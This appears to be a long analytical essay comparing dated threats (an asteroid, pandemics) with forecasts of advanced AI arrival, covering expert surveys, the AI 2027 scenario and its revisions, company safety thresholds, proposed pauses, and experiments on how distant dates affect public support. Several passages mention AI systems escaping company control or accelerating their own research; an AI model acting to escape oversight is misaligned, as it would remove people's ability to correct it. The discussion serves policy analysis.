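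Covid-19 does not seem to have broken the cycle. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare, had raised about $2 billion by 2024, against a shortfall in international funding of about $10 billion a year. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the quickest kind to design against a new virus. The president proposed ending the preparedness grants to states in his 2026 budget request. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and the organisation's budget for 2026–27 is about a fifth smaller than its staff first proposed.

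### A treaty that keeps missing its own dates

In December 2021 the WHO's members began work on a pandemic treaty due in May 2024. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year late, on 20 May 2025. The United States took no part in the final talks, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and sixty of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

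Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for a share of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they receive the data. Richer countries with large drug industries have resisted some of those terms.

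WHO members had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026 but extended the deadline by a year. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that in September one of the agreement's architects warned that delay was dangerous. After that month's round, some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). On 13 November members again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The delegations have a point, because a bad annex could last for decades, but they would find it harder to argue against rushing if anyone knew that the next pandemic would start in 2028.

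### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparedness because it wins no votes. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending on natural disasters in each American county with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. In that period the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million a year on preparedness.

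Later studies support the finding on relief. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that American voters punish leaders for severe weather damage but reward presidents who grant disaster aid and governors who ask for it. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that relief after the 2002 floods in Germany raised the governing party's vote in the flooded areas by about seven percentage points, and that about a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election.

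The finding on preparedness is less secure. Spending of $200 million a year is less than a dollar per American, so few people could have noticed it. Voters might reward preparedness that they could see. The disasters studied also weren't pandemics, although floods and hurricanes, like pandemics, come without a date. The finding fits the American pattern of large emergency bills and shrinking grants, but the study can't show that votes caused that pattern.

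### How much the date explains

The asteroid and the pandemic differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a date, but they can still be compared with other cases. Apophis also had an exact date, but in 2004 there was no agreed threshold for warning governments, and no formal warning went out. In 2025 the warning took three days. This suggests that having a warning procedure mattered more than having a date, though the comparison is weak because the threat from Apophis ended so quickly.

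The procedure also cost little. IAWN sent some emails, and astronomers rearranged their telescope time. Only a mission would have cost serious money, and SMPAG waited on that even with a date and a threshold in place. New START also had an exact expiry date, and it lapsed without a successor.

A policy can have a numerical trigger without a date, but the trigger does little good if it is met too late. In 2017 the World Bank set up a pandemic insurance scheme that would pay out when an outbreak met certain conditions, including that at least 12 weeks had passed since it began. The scheme released its $196 million in the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 had already reached almost every country.

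The number of parties that must agree and how far their interests conflict probably explain more of the gap. Three centres and a small committee could issue the asteroid warning, and nobody lost anything by it. The pandemic annex needs the consent of more than 190 governments that disagree about who should pay. Deflecting 2024 YR4 would have raised similar disputes. The possible impact zone ran from South America across Africa to South Asia. It missed the United States, which has done the most work on deflection, and some specialists wondered whether Washington would have helped for free. One deflection option was a nuclear explosion in space, which treaties forbid.

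A date does have one clear advantage, because planners can compare the time left with the time they need to prepare. SMPAG could put off its decision until April because it knew how many years would remain. A health ministry can't judge the risk of putting off restocking masks until April, because it doesn't know when the next pandemic will start.

Governments also fund searches for asteroids with no predicted impact date. NASA's yearly budget for planetary defence grew from about $4 million in 2009 to $150 million in 2019, although no known asteroid was likely to hit Earth. Scientific American reports that astronomers have found about 16,000 near-Earth asteroids of roughly this size and think some 215,000 remain undiscovered. For each one they find, they can calculate an orbit and list the dates on which it could hit. Disease surveillance can catch an outbreak early, but it cannot produce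 such a list, because the virus that causes the next pandemic may not exist yet.

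## Artificial intelligence: how forecasts of its arrival have moved

A timeline for artificial intelligence (AI) gives a date only for a capability, so the same short timeline is compatible with AI curing most diseases and with AI escaping human control and killing everyone. By contrast, astronomers gave a date for the possible impact of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

Researchers usually ask about harm separately from arrival dates. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

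### Two definitions, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when it would be feasible for machines to outperform people, whether or not anyone adopted them. They asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

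An occupation is made up of tasks, so the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation should be close. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also found a gap between them in a similar survey from 2016, with all tasks forecast to be automated in about 45 years and all occupations in 122.

The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the difference. Before dating full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace four kinds of worker, including truck drivers and surgeons, which may have made them think of obstacles. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. Some respondents may also have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite instructions not to.

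The form of the question mattered too. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years (by 2040), and the second group's within 34 (by 2057). Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight, which produced the combined date of 2047. A newspaper could have quoted the survey for any of these dates, or for 2116, its date for an even chance that all occupations could be automated.

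The survey attracted attention mainly because its dates had moved. A similar survey a year earlier had put high-level machine intelligence at 2060 and full automation at 2164, so the dates came forward by 13 and 48 years. Between 2016 and 2022 the first date had moved by only one year. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two later surveys probably explains much of the change. But the dates for 32 specific tasks included in both surveys, which are easier to check than the broad milestones, came forward by an average of only one year.

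Some of the specific dates have already proved wrong. In 2023 the respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. AI solved one in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The combined forecast was off by about 24 years on a question with an unusually clear answer.

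### Older forecasts

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie conducted the earliest poll on when human-level AI would arrive, asking people attending lectures at University College London. Most of them expected it to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), so the poll does not fit the common claim that human-level AI has always been twenty years away.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found support for the saying that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. They examined 95 published predictions, the earliest from 1950, and more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Rode and Fischbeck later found a similar gap, steady at 21 or 22 years, in forecasts of climate apocalypse. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the predictors knew very little, partly because experts' dates looked just like those of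 non-experts.

Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, rechecked Armstrong and Sotala's data and found that their comparison of experts with non-experts came from misreading a spreadsheet column. They accepted the correction. The cluster at 15 to 25 years did not depend on that mistake, but it is also weak evidence. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it, and a collection of published predictions will miss many people who expect AI to take at least eighty years, because they have little reason to write about it.

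Surveys avoid part of that problem by going to people who had not volunteered a date, and their results show no constant gap:

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people, the largest group from a conference on general AI | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |

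The forecast date moved 21 years later between the first two surveys, although AI had improved quickly. The samples explain part of this. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents in 2012–13 were leading experts, and that 72 had attended a conference devoted to building general intelligence. The definition also became stricter, from a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person in the first survey to one that could do everything better and more cheaply in the later ones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports that in another survey, online readers of an article about a poker-playing program gave a median of 2039, far earlier than the experts did.

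### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known dated forecast in the field. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over programming at a leading company early in 2027, then AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone.

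The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one the AI Futures Project thought most likely, not the median. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past medians from two members, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. These medians are for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
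|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Over five years, the gap between their forecasts shrank from 31 years to four, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. They work together and share a model, so the narrower gap is weak evidence of who was right.

The scenario was specific enough to check, which is rare. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. By August the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also found a clear miss, since there was no sign that the Chinese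 government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted. The group was grading its own work, though it published the details.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also explained how they now date the automation of programming. They start from the factor u by which AI already speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain over working without AI, u − 1, doubles every d months, and that a company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI once the factor reaches U. The time remaining is then

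T = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which gives 21 months, or the spring of 2028. Almost all the uncertainty is about the current state of AI, and u is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average in a survey, which would move the date to the autumn of 2027. An experiment by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found speed-ups as low as 1.04, which would move it to 2030. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thought its own result was too low because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part.

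In November the forecasts moved sharply earlier. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had historically. It would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All six forecasters now think AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

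Several quick calculations support the new date, with answers between July 2027 and mid-2028. They are not independent, since most use data from one company, some of it reported by its own staff. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the main input. The forecasters warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the conclusion.

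### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The dates below come from people who follow the field closely, and they still differ by more than twenty years.

| Source | What is to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to replace a company's whole research staff | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
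| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two rows come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

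The experts' date of 2050 is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance by around 2057. It also gives about a 20% chance by 2039, which is early for anyone planning institutions that take a decade to build.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, because it needed some way to settle the question. The panel's agreement could come years after AGI arrived. Questions about what a panel will think are easy to misreport, and according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after an error of this kind.

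The panel answered in April and May, before METR's visit to Anthropic and the autumn's results in mathematics, so its forecast dates may already be too late. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in the institute's 2022 tournament, and there were signs of the same error in the spring. METR measures the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% success, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

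Patel publicly changed his forecast during 2026. Early that year he thought superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving famous open problems in 2026. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can test whether a new training method improves the model by trying it.

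Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the next step of that argument. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over whether AI can keep improving itself very quickly on a fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If Erdil is right, faster research will soon run short of chips for experiments, and progress will return to roughly its usual speed. His median has also moved. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites his previous median of 2045 for the automation of remote work, a narrower milestone than full automation.

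OpenAI's date is a goal, so missing it would not necessarily mean the company had made a bad forecast. In September the company said it had met its previous goal, building an "automated research intern". In November it estimated that its agents could complete, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Completing about half of such tasks falls far short of running a research programme, though nobody has a good measure of the gap.

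### Why effects may come later than capability

All of these dates are forecasts of when AI could do something, and the effects on society depend on what people then do with it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may find promising drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They add that reformers could speed up trials too, so the delay is partly a choice.

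Kapoor and colleagues also question whether the capabilities are as close as they look. They see a growing gap between AI's very strong performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. If AI research is mostly checkable, as Patel believes, this gap will not hold it back for long, but it might if choosing what to work on matters most.

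Slow adoption of AI protects people from some dangers better than others. It gives workers time to retrain and hospitals time to adapt. It does much less to protect people from a system that escapes a company's control while the company is using it for its own research, because that danger doesn't depend on anyone else adopting the system. A forecaster could therefore expect slow economic effects and still think the existential risk is near.

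The experts on the panel also expect AI to have effects before AGI arrives. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040, ten years before their median date for AGI, AI will have changed human life at least as much as agriculture did.

### Acting on a short or a long timeline

A short timeline justifies measures that would otherwise look extreme. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until security and safety methods catch up. Kokotajlo also wants a pause, as soon as possible.

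Some people who are unsure when AI will arrive still favour planning for the early tail of a forecast instead of its median. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Broad Timelines* argued that work aimed at the next few years is easier to design, because less will have changed, and that AI arriving soon would be more dangerous.

The same short date can also speed up the race that makes AI dangerous. A company that expects superintelligence in 2027 has a strong reason to build it before its rivals do, and a government has a strong reason to help. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about dates, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty.

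Forecasters can also lose credibility if the date passes, and the AI Futures Project has already experienced some of this. In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected that newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. The two can be far apart. On the earlier lognormal curve, with a median of 30 years and a sigma of 1.0, the most likely date is only about 11 years away, so a journalist who switched from one figure to the other would report a delay of 19 years when the forecast had not changed. The headline also turned a date for a capability into a date for the end of humanity.

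The group did invite some of this by putting a year in the title of *AI 2027*. The report became famous partly because of that year, and the cautions inside it got less attention. Anthropic has taken a similar risk by predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but put the chance of its coming true at about 6%. Amodei had earlier given a looser deadline, saying that such AI would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030".

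A long timeline gives governments time to build things that take years, such as expert regulators, treaties with inspections and the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want, but it also makes it easier not to start any of them. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?*, and only 28% expected AI ever to do all jobs as well as people. Most of those who did thought it was more than twenty years away. Oddly, more people (34%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, although AI ought to match people at all jobs first. Politicians who wait for voters to demand preparation could wait a long time, but researchers have had to run experiments to test how much a date changes what voters want.

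*"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, a 2025 piece by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, argues that the old disagreement over whether to prepare for advanced AI is out of date. In 2016, an 8,500-word essay defended a chance above 10% of advanced AI by 2036. Toner considers both "we should prepare" and "that would be a waste of time" sensible positions for that period. By 2025, most forecasts from company leaders and well-known sceptics ranged from about three to twenty years, so even the sceptics' dates fell within the careers of people now in government.

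Her description fits Erdil's 2040, though the expert panel's median is later. International bodies often take more than ten years to set up, so a government that accepts either forecast should start on them now, but it should not rely on them if it accepts Kokotajlo's.

### Triggers in place of dates

A rule that ties action to an event can avoid the argument about dates. Astronomers adopted such a rule when they agreed to warn governments about any sizeable asteroid with more than a 1% chance of impact. Several AI companies have adopted similar thresholds that require new precautions once their models reach a stated ability.

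One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed such a speed-up from its current models.

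Counting expected progress makes sense because a trigger that requires proof may come too late, as the World Bank's pandemic insurance did. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a company could go from clear evidence to loss of control in months, and new security measures might take longer. But a trigger based on expected progress still depends on a forecast, made by the company whose work it would restrict.

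Outside measurement would help, as it did with the asteroid. METR provides some, and in November it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast research was accelerating. METR could reach that conclusion because Anthropic had given it access, which a company can withdraw.

Amodei would block the training or use of models that reach certain abilities unless safety has kept up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would instead cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, partly because the science of judging whether a model is dangerous is too weak to settle disputes. A cap on computing is easier to measure, but it also restricts harmless research.

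Either rule needs someone able to enforce it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement gives no date and does not call for a slowdown, but argues that the world may need the option to slow down and currently lacks it. Its request is reasonable under almost any timeline.

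### The measures of late 2026

American policy now mixes dates and triggers. On 29 September President Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

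These deadlines are near and precise, so anyone can see within weeks whether the companies have met them. But they cover audits and paperwork and do not depend on how capable the next models are, so a company could meet them all and still train the system that Kokotajlo fears.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, does not depend on a forecast date. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A wrong forecast would not make such a law fail, but a bad definition could. An article in the magazine Reason argues that the listed traits would make today's AI illegal. The bill has not become law. Casar now wants the next Congress to give priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That Congress sits until January 2029, more than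 a year after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace human researchers.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two sets of forecasters quickly estimated what such measures would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did.

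| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not covered |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for superintelligence, with a 60-day wait |

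The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues during it. The 14-day wait has more effect because it applies to every new AI model, and each one that starts late also delays its successor. But researchers can keep using the previous AI model while they wait, and it is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait repeated over several generations adds up to a delay of 126 days, or about four months. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

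The estimate of "2 to 3 days" seems too precise to trust. In August the same model put the chance of the speed-up that METR reported in November below 4%, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. The order of the measures is more likely to be right, since it follows from what each one interrupts. If Erdil is right, the waiting period matters even less, because AI contributes less to its own progress and the wait has less to slow down.

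Critics disagreed about whether small steps are worthwhile. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's first proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new figures, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. Lifland, however, saw some value in a company practising a method that a law might later require of everyone.

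Lifland's larger objection is that learning to control superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. The delay he wants would therefore need China's agreement. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and believes that companies can build such AI safely with the right choices, though he has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

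## Experiments on whether distant or uncertain dates weaken action

People who argue about AI timelines tend to assume that a near date prompts the public and governments to act, and that a distant or uncertain one lets them relax. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have tested this idea, mostly with surveys and games played for small sums of money. The surveys usually vary how far away a threat is, while the games usually vary how much players know about where the danger lies or when it will arrive.

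### Why a distant event should seem abstract

The usual reason for expecting distance to matter is construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed in the late 1990s. It holds that people think about distant events in more abstract terms. On this theory, people would think of a flood in 2090 as a general danger, but a flood next week would make them think about what to carry upstairs. Distance in space, distance between people and improbability are supposed to have the same effect.

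In an experiment published in 1998, Liberman and Trope asked students to imagine doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year and choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". Students who imagined next year chose the abstract descriptions more often, by 0.92 standard deviations. At that gap, a random student from the next-year group would give more abstract answers than a random student from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time.

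Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project that tested 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. The gap shrank to 0.08 standard deviations, and the 74% fell to 52%, where 50% would mean no effect. Making an event less likely had no detectable effect on how abstractly people thought about it.

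*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory, arguing that many of the replication's participants were inattentive or not reading in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the instructions meant to create distance were weak or confusing. It reports an effect of time both in a reanalysis of part of the data and in a new experiment. The dispute is unresolved, but an effect that disappears when participants are a little distracted is unlikely to explain how whole countries treat threats decades away. The theory also explains inaction only if abstract thinking makes people do less, and the replication tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract.

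### Bringing climate change closer

Campaigners took up the idea that distance weakens action because climate change seemed to fit it well. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) describes the common complaint that pictures of distant animals make the problem look remote, and that people would act if they saw it as close.

van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the research and found little support for this. In opinion polls most people already say that climate change is happening now and nearby. People who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer do not reliably lead to more action. One possible reason is that someone who sees the danger clearly may still think their own efforts futile unless millions of others join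 in.

But someone who tells pollsters that climate change has begun may still think its worst effects, such as the collapse of an ocean current, are a century off. The review is therefore better evidence against the campaigns than against the idea that the date of a catastrophe matters.

Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro directly tested the effect of dates in *Discounting or Ideology*, an online survey of 801 Americans in November 2013. Everyone read that the world was close to a climate tipping point and that scientists did not know exactly when it would come. The text then called for action, either with no deadline or "immediately", "within 1 year" or "within 10 years". The deadline made no overall difference to people's willingness to cut their own emissions or to their support for a legal cap on emissions or more federal spending.

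Political ideology mattered far more than the deadline. Conservatives were more supportive of the cap and of spending when the deadline was less pressing, so an urgent date may have put off the people who most needed persuading. Bolsen and his co-authors suspect that deadlines cannot have much effect on an issue that is already so political. The sample was small for so many groups, and it leaned towards educated people who had probably made up their minds.

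### Impatience or distrust

Distant dates reduce support for policies that cost money now and bring benefits later. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested this in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future* (2012). They told Americans that Social Security, the public pension system, would eventually run short of money, and described a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now to avoid much larger changes later. Some people read that the shortfall would come in five years, and others read 40. Support for the reform was nearly 20% higher among those who read five years.

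Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, report that people doubted that the reform would work and that politicians would keep their word for 40 years. They found little sign that people worried they would be dead by then, or that they cared less about the future, as the discount rates economists apply to future benefits would imply. Telling some people that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" shrank the gap considerably. Among people who trusted the government, the date hardly mattered.

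Voters who distrust future governments can look impatient even when they are not. Suppose a voter values a benefit in 40 years as highly as one today, but thinks there is a 2% chance each year that some future government will spend the money on something else. The money then has a 90% chance of still being there after five years and a 45% chance after 40, so the voter will strongly prefer a reform that delivers the same benefit in five years. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* (Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes between valuing benefits less because they come later and valuing them less because they are less certain.

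Trust in government can't be randomly assigned, so the people who trusted it may have differed in other ways too. The reassurance was randomly assigned, however, and its effect was in the same direction. In later studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that people were more willing to pay higher taxes when the law reserved the money for a stated purpose, and when their own local government, rather than Congress, oversaw the project.

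Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, looked for a more selfish motive. In April 2023, 2,405 British people each chose one from each of eight pairs of imaginary life-saving policies, which differed in cost, purpose, number of lives saved and how long the benefits would take to arrive. People aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy whose benefits would take 50 years to arrive than one whose benefits would take ten, and 32 points less likely to choose one whose benefits would take 100.

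Barnfield found that support for a policy declined steadily as its benefits moved further into the future. It did not drop sharply for benefits arriving after respondents' deaths, as it should if people cared only about benefits they would live to see. The number of lives saved mattered more than the date, and people would usually accept a long wait for a policy that saved 100,000. An existential threat involves far more lives than that, so on this evidence a distant date should not destroy public support for preventing one. However, the policies were hypothetical, and respondents did not have to pay the taxes.

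### Three dates for transformative AI

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment on AI arrival dates with 2,440 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to let machines replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One of these groups read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The fourth group got no date.

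All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including universal basic income, limits on automation, and public money for retraining.

According to the published abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, they found that reading the forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change which policies they wanted.

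Only the 2060 date, the most distant of the three, raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports a suggestion from the researchers, who did not test credibility directly, that people may have found 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption. The dates may have hardly differed in effect, because one group can just pass the usual test of significance while another just misses it. The pooled result would also fit a small effect of about the same size for every date.

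According to the same account, reading a date did little to change when participants themselves expected to see job losses, so those who read "2026" did not necessarily believe it. Menon and Zhang showed that naming an early date does not persuade people, which is important for campaigners, but they could not show how people would behave if they believed the date.

The threat in the experiment was losing a job. People can prepare for that privately, by saving or learning a new trade, and many expect to find other work. They may react differently to a date for human extinction.

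Bolsen and his co-authors blamed politics when their climate deadlines had no effect, but that explanation fits AI less well. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. Dates barely changed policy preferences on either subject, so party loyalty is probably not the whole explanation.

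### A game about preventing a disaster

None of these surveys varied how vague a date was. Economists and biologists have studied uncertainty mainly through the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, each player keeps whatever they have not paid in. If it falls short, a disaster may cost them all of that remaining money.

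If everyone pays a fair share of €20, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player ends up with an average of €4 when the chance of disaster is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile at 90%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half the groups reached the target even at 90%, and most groups facing lower risks failed. At 10%, players were right not to pay, because they would have given up half their money to remove a one-in-ten chance of losing it.

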